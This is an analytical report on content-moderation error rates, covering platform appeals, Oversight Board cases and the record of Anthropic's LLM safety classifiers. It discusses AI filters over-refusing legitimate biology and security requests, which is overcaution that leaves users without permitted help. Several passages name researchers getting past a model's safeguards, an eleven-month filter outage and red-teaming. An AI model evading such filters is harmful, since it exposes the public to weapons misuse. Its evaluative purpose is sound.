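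TikTok's EU complaints support the same conclusion. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million times in six months. It removed about 112 million items in the EU in that time, so the 2.4% error rate implied by its EU precision figure would mean only 2.7 million mistakes. Some of the reversals must concern suspended accounts or videos that TikTok had shown to fewer people rather than removed, but the reversals are about 2.7% even of all 259 million actions. The EU precision figure therefore seems to leave out many mistakes that TikTok itself corrected, and the 4.8% is safer to use in a forecast. The 4.8% is also compatible with Meta's measured error of about one removal in ten, if roughly half of the TikTok users whose videos were wrongly removed got them back.

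### What outside reviewers decide

An out-of-court dispute body is an independent organisation, certified under the DSA, that issues non-binding reviews of platforms' decisions. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. In the second half, Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of 7,770 decided disputes. Maynard leaves open whether stronger cases were reaching this stage or platforms were too lenient when reviewing their own decisions. A more mundane explanation, drawn from the records of one of these bodies, fits the increase better.

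Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the content and judges whether the platform followed its own policies. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the Centre can make a default decision, which is a ruling for the user without a review. For disputes over content still online, it can instead follow the user's link and judge what it finds. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026:

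| Type of decision | Number | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed: removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reviewed: content left up | about 2,160 | 63% |
| Reviewed: suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All reviewed decisions | 2,907 | 59% |
| Default decisions | 7,378 | always |

If default decisions count as losses, platforms lost 9,092 of 10,285 cases, or 88%. That figure is inflated, because platforms would still have "lost" 72% of cases if the Centre had sided with them in every case it reviewed. Appeals Centre Europe now leads with the 59% figure, but its first *Transparency Report* (2025) led with the share of all decisions that overturned the platform, which was more than three-quarters of over 1,500. That share probably included default decisions too.

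Most default decisions concern suspended accounts. The Centre began accepting disputes about suspensions in June 2025 and received more than 5,000 eligible ones, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150. This is probably why platforms' overall loss rate jumped between the first and second halves of the year.

A default decision is evidence only that the platform didn't send the content. The Centre says that platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, or send only the short biography from the user's profile. YouTube gave a different reason in 2025, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. It said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards that YouTube needed before it could share user data. The two have since made a data-sharing agreement.

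The missing cases also make the reviewed ones harder to interpret. The Centre overturned about 306 removals out of nearly 1,800 decisions on removed content, about two thirds of which were default decisions. The platforms' error rate in these disputes could therefore be anywhere from about 17%, if they were right in all the cases they didn't send, to about 84%, if they were wrong in all of them. The 52% is a fair estimate only if platforms sent a typical selection, and nobody outside the platforms can check that.

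The 59% also mostly describes missed harms rather than wrongful removals, because almost three quarters of the reviewed cases were about content that a platform had left up. The relevant figure for removals is the 52%, which comes from fewer than 600 people who cared enough to go to an outside body. One of them was a Czech photographer whose artistic nude Facebook had removed even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so. A few hundred such cases show that platforms make clear mistakes, but they are far too few and too unusual to estimate the error rate across hundreds of millions of removals.

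### Disputes over content left up

The disputes over content left up are more valuable because outside evidence on false negatives is rare. Platforms' own complaint systems produce little of it. YouTube received 489,532 complaints in the first half of 2025, and only 5,782 of them, about 1%, came from people who wanted something taken down. At the Appeals Centre, 39% of eligible disputes were over content left up.

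The Centre found that about 1,350 of the 2,160 items it reviewed broke the platform's own rules. Many of these are worse failures than a classifier missing a post, because someone had reported the content and the platform left it up anyway. In March 2026, for example, the organisation Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram posts around a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many were about comments comparing Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules plainly forbid. The Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, and several of the posts were still online.

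Campaigners sought out these posts, so the 63% can't be converted into a miss rate. Three organisations that monitor hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes and won 68% of them. Without those three, the rate would be a little under 60%. The Slovak group digiQ, whose disputes mostly concerned hate speech in Slovak, had the highest rate, at 84%. That may be because filters do worse in smaller languages, but digiQ may also have picked stronger cases.

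Comparing the two kinds of dispute within one policy area is more informative. Under the rules on restricted goods, the Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals and none of the 19 decisions to leave content up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of 77 removals and 70% of more than 1,400 decisions to leave posts up. Platforms may be too strict about goods and too lenient about hate speech, which a single error rate for the whole service would hide. Different people bring the two kinds of dispute, so the comparison is only weak evidence of this. An LLM company could look for the same pattern by reporting wrongful blocks and missed harms separately for each topic it filters.

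Platforms evidently dispute many of these rulings. The Centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on cases from the three monitoring groups and knows of only a handful that they carried out. Google reported implementing none of the verdicts against it in the first half of 2025. So some of the 1,350 "misses" may be disagreements about what a vague rule means, though that seems unlikely for the football comments.

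### Unfounded complaints

People also misuse appeals, and the DSA lets platforms stop handling complaints from those who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded ones. According to Maynard, platforms reported 1,654,304 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube accounted for 1,516,915. They reported 438 suspensions for unfounded reports about other people's content.

Maynard concludes that platforms suspend far more people for unfounded appeals than for unfounded reports. YouTube's figure may not support that. Six months earlier, YouTube reported no suspensions because, it said, it did not restrict users' ability to complain. Google did report 114,362 suspensions for advertisements on YouTube, but that number counted appeals rather than people. If YouTube's later figure also counts appeals, it could describe a much smaller group of persistent complainers. If it counts people,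 each must have filed at least two unfounded complaints, for a total of over three million of YouTube's 7.0 million complaints.

Unfounded complaints on that scale would lower the reversal rate. Leaving three million of them out would raise YouTube's rate from under 10% to about 17%, still far below its earlier figures. How a platform labels weak appeals can matter even more when there are few of them. In *Report Appeals*, Automattic, which owns Tumblr, lists 161 appeals over past reports. It approved none, rejected two and classed 159 as invalid, so it upheld its decision in 1% of appeals if the invalid ones count and 100% if they don't.

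Google closes complaints from flagged users without assessing them. This saves reviewers' time but can hide errors, because a user whose posts a classifier keeps misclassifying has good reason to appeal repeatedly. If reviewers make the same mistake as the classifier, they will reject those appeals, and the user with the most useful evidence of a fault will appear to be abusing the system.

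## What Oversight Board rulings reveal about automated enforcement

Published error rates rarely show why a system made a mistake. The Oversight Board's rulings often do, because the Board questions Meta about how it handled a post and publishes much of what it learns. But the rulings don't show how common each kind of mistake is.

The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), written by a group of Board members, draws general lessons from the cases. It accepts that large platforms need automation. Its main concern is that software repeats human mistakes quickly and widely and handles context badly, which leads to both wrongful removals and missed harms. It recommends that platforms tell users why a post came down and whether software made the decision, and let them explain the context when they appeal. It also recommends that platforms test their systems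 on the most vulnerable users and in languages other than English, and give outside researchers data. The paper contains few numbers, so its argument depends mostly on the cases.

### Context that the classifier missed

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Meta's rules banned such nudity but explicitly allowed it for breast cancer awareness. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a nudity classifier removed the post, and Meta's systems failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "Breast Cancer" on the image. The user appealed, but possibly no person reviewed the appeal. Meta restored the post in early December, after the Board had selected the case and breast cancer awareness month had ended.

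Meta argued that the Board should drop the case because the company had already restored the post. The Board refused and overturned the removal. It recommended that Meta get better at detecting text in images, tell users when software has made a decision, and let them appeal automated nudity removals to a person. It also asked Meta to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals.

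Meta improved its text detection in July 2021. In one 30-day period in 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to human review that Meta would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. Meta doesn't say how many of those posts reviewers left up, so we can't tell how many wrongful removals the change prevented. It didn't prevent all of them, since Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen more awareness posts that Meta removed under the same nudity policy, including drawings of symptoms and pictures of mastectomy scars.

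Automated systems can also miss harmful content when they lack context. The Oversight Board's 2024 paper describes a Polish Facebook post that showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's automated systems missed the reference to suicide, and Meta left the post up. The hydrochloric acid riddle described earlier works in much the same way.

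An LLM filter that reads the whole conversation is unlikely to overlook a heading in Portuguese. But the nudity exception depends on the user's purpose, which is harder to judge in a chatbot conversation. Anyone who could read the Brazilian post could see that it was educational. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack, though, may ask the same question about how a virus infects cells, and either can claim to be a vaccine researcher, so better language understanding will not enable a filter to distinguish them.

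### One mistaken entry, many removals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that turned the national police crest into a picture of three officers beating someone on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had wrongly added the image to a Media Matching Service bank, Meta's name for a collection of hashes its software uses to find copies of known content. Meta required two reviewers to agree for this kind of bank, so presumably two people made the same mistake.

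The software then removed copies of the cartoon across Facebook. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals. This triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta removed it only after the Board took up the case. It then restored the remaining copies and cancelled the strikes (penalty points against an account).

The user who brought the case was one of the five who had lost their appeals. The 210 who won already had their posts back, so they had nothing to take to the Board. The Board therefore learned of the faulty entry only because Meta had also wrongly rejected an appeal over the same picture.

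Meta did not let the Board publish how many copies of the image it had removed. If about 3% of users appealed, as on YouTube in 2020, there were roughly 7,000. A random audit of 2,300 posts from half a billion removals would have had only about a 3% chance of including even one of them. Appeals exposed the problem because 98% of those about this image succeeded. Reversal rates are a poor measure of a platform's overall error rate, but they can be very good for locating a specific fault, provided that someone acts on them.

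The Board asked Meta to recheck banked content that users often appeal successfully, to set time limits for doing so, and to publish error rates for its banks. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses enforcement on a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt this feature. Staff already removed heavily appealed items from some established banks within 48 hours.

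Meta declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for one component could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. This is a reasonable point about the overall error rate, but in the Colombian case, the later step corrected the error 210 times while the bank kept removing the cartoon.

LLM companies that match uploads against lists of banned images face the same risk. Classifiers don't use such lists, but a single classifier judges every user's requests. If its training data wrongly label a harmless topic as dangerous, it may block that topic for everyone who asks about it. This error would be harder to notice than the mistake with the cartoon, because users word their questions differently and few can appeal. To find it, the company would have to group blocked requests by topic and have people check each group.

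### Lowered thresholds in the 2023 war

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, violent and graphic posts surged on Meta's platforms. Meta lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza under its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. It had not reversed the change by 11 December.

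The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* concerns an Instagram video from November that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza. The caption blamed the Israeli army and tagged human rights and news organisations. Software removed the video as too graphic and rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. It rejected the appeal because the classifier was highly confident that the video broke the rules.

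Meta's rules banned showing internal organs, but when Meta reviewed the video again, it could not tell whether any were visible. It concluded that the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen either way, because the user had shared it to raise awareness. The Board overturned the removal and accepted the warning screen, but objected that Meta was also excluding the video from its recommendations to other users.

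The Oversight Board suggested that the lower threshold may have contributed to the removal. That is uncertain, because the video might have scored high enough to be removed at the normal threshold too. The case is better evidence against automatic appeals, because an appeal that relies on the same score as the original decision will almost always reach the same result.

The Board's 2024 paper goes further and links the lower thresholds to "drastic removal" of permitted content, but it gives no figures. Even if Meta had published its precision for those weeks, it might not have revealed the damage. The hypothetical service described earlier wrongly removes 100 posts in a million and has a precision of 80%. Suppose a war raises the share of rule-breaking posts from 0.1% to 1%, and a lower threshold raises recall from 40% to 60% and the false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.2%. Out of a million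 posts, the service would then remove 6,000 correctly and 1,980 wrongly. Wrongful removals would rise almost twentyfold, while precision would fall only from 80% to 75%.

Wrongful removals can also do more harm in a war. Few journalists could get into Gaza, so ordinary users' posts were an important source of news and possible evidence of war crimes. Meta told the Board that it keeps rule-breaking content for one year. The Board wanted Meta to preserve possible evidence of atrocities for longer.

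The second war case, the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, had a different cause. It concerns a Facebook video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta had put the footage in a matching bank because its rules banned images of victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, even in posts condemning the attack. The Board agreed that removing the video followed Meta's rules at the time.

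But hostages' families soon began sharing such videos to campaign for their relatives' release. Around 20 October, Meta started allowing these videos, but only from accounts in cross-check, a programme that guarantees selected accounts extra human review. Other users had to wait until 16 November, and the exception covered only new posts. Meta didn't announce the change until 5 December. The Board overturned the removal and found that Meta had been too slow to extend the exception. The software had worked as intended, but the rule it was enforcing no longer suited the situation.

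An LLM company might also lower its thresholds in an emergency, for example after someone finds a new way around its filter. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it blocked almost all biology questions at the launch of Fable 5. A chatbot filter might stop a journalist from getting help to translate or analyse a war video, though it would not take the video offline. The company would also need a plan for ending its emergency settings, since Meta's were still in force after two months.

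### A banned word that changed its meaning

In early 2025, a Facebook user in Kenya mocked a politician's statement by saying it was meant for "tugeges". Meta had added the word to its list of slurs in January 2024, as an insult to the Kikuyu, the country's largest ethnic group. According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, software removed the comment and gave the user a strike. The user appealed to Meta, and a human moderator upheld the removal.

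Experts told the Board that many Kenyans now used the word for blindly loyal voters of any ethnicity. Meta removed it from its slur list in July 2025, after the Board had begun asking questions, and restored the comment five months after the user had posted it. The Board overturned the removal of the comment in December 2025 (Meta, *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, 2025). Its judgement is open to dispute, because a Kenyan government agency had warned that the word was demeaning, although the agency did not treat it as hate speech.

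Human review didn't catch the mistake because the moderator was applying the same list as the software. The Oversight Board acknowledged that both had followed Meta's guidance, so anyone relabelling the comment under that guidance would have counted the removal as correct. Meta's precision figure, under which about 9% of Facebook removals are wrong, therefore leaves out errors of this kind. An LLM filter can have the same problem if its blocklist is out of date or its policy is too broad.

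The Board recommended giving users a chance to edit a post that may break the hate speech rules. Meta had already tried something similar, and over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered a warning before publication, according to the Oversight Board's 2024 paper. The paper doesn't report how many users then changed their posts, and in the Kenyan case the Board called Meta's evidence on the effectiveness of such measures tentative.

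Chatbot users can already reword a blocked question, but that helps only if they know what to change. A message that identifies the problem would help them, though it would also help attackers.

### Strikes and lost accounts

The Oversight Board first ruled on a permanent account ban in June 2026. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta referred the case to the Board, which agreed that the posts were credible threats and upheld the ban.

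The Board was much more critical of how Meta had reached that outcome. Meta had missed both threats when they appeared and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, an option that a victim without contacts at Meta would not have had. After her first complaint, Meta removed a post containing a sexual insult but left the threats up, and it found them only on a second review.

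Meta can ban an account for a single very serious violation or for too many strikes, which expire after a year. This account was just under the strike limit. Meta had restricted it ten times, but only by blocking live broadcasts, which is a weak penalty for someone whose offences are ordinary posts. Meta had no temporary suspension for Instagram accounts.

Because the ban was justified, the case doesn't show wrongful strikes adding up to a lost account. The evidence for that is weaker and comes from public comments. The Board received more than 750, many from people who said Meta had banned them over child sexual exploitation content they had never posted. Some said their appeals failed within moments. The Board called many of these experiences anecdotal, but concluded that an appeal is not effective if the decision goes through the same automated process again.

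Such accounts of wrongful bans are plausible even when the average error rate is low. By Facebook's own figures, its automation wrongly removes at most about two in 10,000 permitted posts in the EU. A typical user who publishes 200 posts a year would expect at most about 0.04 wrongful removals a year. If the classifier misjudged 5% of a breast cancer charity's posts, the charity would expect ten wrongful removals from the same number of posts. One of Meta's pages gives five strikes as the threshold for a 30-day block on creating content, and another gives ten. If every removal carried a strike, the charity could reach either threshold without breaking a rule.

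During the war, Meta reduced this risk by not giving strikes for removals that its matching banks made automatically. The Board approved of this in the hostage case. The precaution makes sense when a company expects more mistakes than usual, but it doesn't restore wrongly removed posts.

OpenAI cuts off organisations whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, which could punish them for repeated false alarms in the same way. A virology lab may trigger a filter every day with legitimate work, and resending a blocked question can add another flag. The missed threats are a bigger worry for chatbots than for Instagram, because the person a chatbot user plans to harm will probably never see the conversation.

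### Which cases the Board hears and what Meta does with its advice

The Board overturned Meta in all five removal cases described here, but these cases are not a representative sample of Meta's removals. Users can appeal to the Board only after exhausting Meta's own appeal process, and the Board then picks a small number of what it calls "emblematic cases", which tend to be difficult or to raise wider issues. Meta itself referred the account case, in which the Board sided with the company.

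Summary decisions push the Oversight Board's overturn rate up almost automatically. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines them as decisions about posts on which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected the case. If 40 out of 100 decisions were summary decisions, and the Board overturned Meta in all of them and in half of the other 60, its overturn rate would be 70%. The rate would depend heavily on how many summary decisions the Board chose to issue.

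Meta had also restored the posts in all five removal cases before the Board ruled. It only needed to review the post more carefully in the breast cancer, cartoon and Al-Shifa cases, but it first had to change a rule in the hostage and Kenyan cases. More accurate software could have prevented some of these errors, but it would still have enforced the slur list in the Kenyan case.

Meta is moving to more advanced AI models for content moderation. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the change but warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want Meta to audit the models regularly and publish its test results. The Board has also had "really preliminary" talks with other technology companies about advising them, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand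 its powers in 2026* (2025).

The Board's recommendations, which Meta can reject, matter more for future errors than its rulings on individual posts. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and reports that Meta has implemented, is working on or says it already follows 74% of them. Social Media Today later reported that Meta had "implemented" 75% of more than 300. If that figure also includes work in progress and recommendations Meta says it already follows, the share Meta has carried out is lower.

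*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the Board by the end of 2025. Meta's progress appendix for that half-year lists 89 of them and marks 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and two as having no further updates. The appendix leaves out the rest, so 21 is not the total completed over all five years.

The label "complete" is Meta's own description of its progress on the Oversight Board's recommendations. In the breast cancer case, the Board asked Meta to tell users when software removes their posts. Meta later reported that it had done this worldwide, but in December 2023 the Board was still waiting for evidence. In the same case, the Board asked Meta to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals. Meta may have done so privately, but it published its first precision estimate almost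 five years after the ruling.

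## Error records of deployed LLM filters

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the fullest public record of an LLM filter in use. The record consists mostly of averages and percentage changes that Anthropic announced when it released or revised the model. It includes no precision figure based on relabelled samples, like Meta's, and no appeals against individual blocks.

### How the Fable 5 filter changed

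Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that these classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts correct and wrongful blocks together. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, and it deliberately routed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Opus 4.8.

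On 12 June, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic withdrew the model and brought it back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more. The gain in safety may have been small, because Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities.

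Whether a blocked coding request counts as an error depends on how Anthropic classifies it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as testing a client's network by breaking into it. They are not meant to block benign work, such as debugging or installing security patches. In the fourth group, "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems, Anthropic allows many requests but blocks "a large fraction" as a safety margin. Blocking a security tester who has the client's written permission is therefore correct by Anthropic's definition, though the tester would surely call it a mistake.

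The biology filter changed most in August. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and outside experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. Users can now expect far fewer fallbacks for questions about symptoms, lab results or textbook biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so professional biologists need verified access to other Claude models with looser safeguards.

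If the new classifier blocks nothing that the old one allowed, the 85% cut means that 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were for requests that Anthropic has since decided to answer. Measured against the August rules, the launch filter's precision was at most 15%, compared with about 91% for Facebook's removals. The share of blocks that stopped someone dangerous must have been even lower, because the remaining 15 include honest researchers. The low precision was mainly a result of Anthropic's policy, since a filter set to block nearly all biology will be imprecise however well it recognises biology.

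We can't tell whether the revision let more harm through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no recall figure for either version. The retrained classifier may be better at distinguishing requests it should block from those it should allow, but Anthropic also moved the line between them. Only the better ability to distinguish them would improve the filter without missing more harm.

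Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that it had 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 85% probably refers to the same cut made in August, because a second cut of that size would have left only about 2% of the original fallbacks. The 60% is hard to interpret without knowing the starting point. If Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the stricter July classifier, some of the improvement only reversed the July change.

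Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable in that area. Anthropic expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A platform's error rate should fall as its classifiers improve, unless its rules or users change. But an LLM company may make its filter stricter each time it releases a more capable model, so wrongful blocks can increase even while the classifiers get better.

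### What an average per session hides

The rate of under 5% is an average over everyone who uses the model, so the rate for one group can be much higher. Suppose 3% of sessions are about biology and all of them fall back, while 2% of other sessions do. The overall rate is then 4.9%, which fits Anthropic's figure, even though biologists are blocked in every session. If biology fallbacks then drop by 85%, the overall rate falls only to about 2.4%. A nurse would notice a large improvement, but a virologist might notice none because virology is among the topics that Anthropic still blocks.

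Cunningham and colleagues found the same problem in Anthropic's earlier filters. They set several classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One classifier, a probe that reads the main model's internal activity, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others. Two filters with the same average refusal rate can therefore treat scientists quite differently.

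The average can also fall because people stop sending requests that the filter would block. In its help page on Claude Sonnet 4.5's API filters, Anthropic advises developers to rephrase requests to avoid biology where their application doesn't need it, or to switch to the older Sonnet 4. Developers who take this advice lower the measured block rate without making the filter more accurate.

Counting sessions also hides how long a block's effect lasts. In Claude's apps, the conversation stays on the Opus model after a fallback until the user switches back. For developers who use automatic fallback, Anthropic's servers send later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those later answers carry no fallback marker because no classifier blocked them, so a developer who counts only markers will miss them. One false alarm early in a long coding session could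 leave a weaker model handling most of the session.

Fortune (2026) reported that, after criticism, Anthropic stopped quietly downgrading certain requests, so users can at least see that a switch has happened. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, because those tasks are not a sample of what users ask.

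### Who pays for a blocked request

Anthropic publishes no false positive rate for any topic, but its billing rules give a hint. According to Bricken and colleagues, customers at Fable 5's launch paid nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a stricter rule, under which customers now pay for such blocks in biology, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and frontier LLM development (work that could help build competing models). They still don't pay for early blocks in cybersecurity or in a general category for other harms.

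Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges in the categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026, which implies that wrongful blocks are more common in cybersecurity. It is unclear how much more common they are, partly because Anthropic's two explanations differ. The developer documentation refers to low "volumes" of false positives, while Anthropic's page for users refers to the lowest false positive "rates". A filter that wrongly blocked half of all harmless biology questions would still produce a low volume of false positives if few people asked such questions.

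Researchers also pay for honest biology questions that the classifier blocks, but usually very little. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked question of 400 tokens would cost less than half a cent, and one with 100,000 tokens of attached research papers would cost a dollar. If the question then goes to Opus, the customer also pays for that answer, although a credit usually covers the extra cost of loading the conversation into a second model.

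When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the question and the text already written, whatever the category. The billing rules therefore protect customers from only some of the cost of wrongful blocks, depending on when the classifier acts.

### Narrower filters on ordinary traffic

Anthropic has published better figures for filters with the much narrower task of blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an early version of these filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

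In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested the 2026 successor on real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of them. The test was a "shadow deployment", run silently like Meta's tests of new moderation tools.

Most of the nearly eightfold drop from 0.38% to 0.05% probably has causes other than a better design. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system refuses about a third less than that. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, each of which can contain many queries, and that may account for much of the remaining difference. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system takes far less compute to run.

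A company largely chooses these rates when it sets the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a large set of real conversations, to tune three of their four systems to a target refusal rate of 0.1%. On Anthropic's real traffic, the rates were about a third to three quarters of that target, so WildChat was only a rough guide to how often the same filter would refuse Anthropic's own users.

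Comparing these filters with Fable 5's requires converting sessions into queries. If a classifier flags each query independently with probability p, the share of sessions with at least one flag is

share of sessions = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of queries in a session. For sessions of 20 queries, a 5% session rate corresponds to about 0.26% of queries. That is five times the 0.05% of the narrower filter, rather than the hundred times that the raw figures suggest. Flags probably cluster in sessions about sensitive topics, so the calculation is only approximate. The rest of the gap is unsurprising, because Fable 5's launch filter covered most of biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity.

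The narrow filter's false positive rate is close to that of platforms. It flags five queries in 10,000, and since nearly all queries are harmless, its false positive rate can't be much higher than that. Facebook's automation wrongly removes at most about two permitted posts in 10,000, by the company's own figures. However, Facebook's figure covers all its rules, while Anthropic's covers a single kind of danger. A chatbot with a similar filter for each of ten dangers might wrongly block several times the share of items that Facebook does.

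The narrow filter could match Facebook's 91% precision, however, only if about 45 of every 100,000 queries were real attempts to get help with such weapons, which seems far too many. If the true number is one in 100,000 and the filter catches it, 49 of every 50 blocks are wrongful and precision is 2%. The platform record may therefore give a reasonable idea of how often a narrow LLM filter will disturb ordinary users, but it would badly mislead anyone judging whether a particular blocked user meant harm.

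### Eleven months without a filter

The most detailed disclosure about missed harms concerns chats between Anthropic's models and the outside contractors it pays to converse with them and rate their answers. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on these chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody saw any flags that might have revealed the fault.

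Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations might be dual-use.

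This is reassuring, but the review has two gaps. It could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised as dangerous, so it can't be used to estimate how much Sonnet 5 missed. Staff also seem to have left at least 348 of the flagged red-teaming transcripts unread. This matters because Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, including as a red-teamer, and a red-teamer would have had a good excuse for asking about weapons.

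The review also suggests that real attempts are very rare. If the filter had been on and flagged 0.05% of these exchanges, it would have blocked about 66,000. The staff found only a handful of possibly worrying conversations outside the deliberate tests, so nearly all of those blocks would have been wrongful or would have stopped authorised testing. Contractors may behave better than the public, so this is weak evidence about ordinary users.

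No error rate would have exposed this failure, because a classifier's precision and recall cover only the traffic it screens. The faulty entry in Meta's matching bank led to a wave of successful appeals, but contractors whose dangerous questions were answered had no reason to complain, and the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely that other similar problems existed. A separate flaw let a few contractors use models outside their assigned work, including the very capable Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks with no classifiers blocking biological misuse.

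### Account bans and appeals

Anthropic does publish appeal counts, but only for account bans. The latest counts are on its Transparency Hub (2026), and the earlier rows come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
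| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Anthropic doesn't say how many appeals it decided, so the last column divides by all appeals filed. If some were still waiting for a decision, the reversal rate among decided appeals was higher than the one shown.

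In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and the reversal rate rose from about 3% to about 11%. As on YouTube in 2020, the share of users who appealed barely changed while far more appeals succeeded, so the bans may well have become less accurate.

But the reversal rate would also have risen by about as much, with no change in the accuracy of the bans, if reviewers had granted a quarter of justified appeals in late 2025 and four fifths in early 2026. The mix of bans may have changed too. The two 2025 editions mention only breaches of the Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules on what people may do with its models. The 2026 editions add breaches of its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. A user banned for apparently being in the wrong country may find it easier to prove a mistake than one banned for abuse. The January 2026 edition already listed these added grounds,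 when the reversal rate was still 3.3%, so they could explain the rise only if such bans became much more common afterwards.

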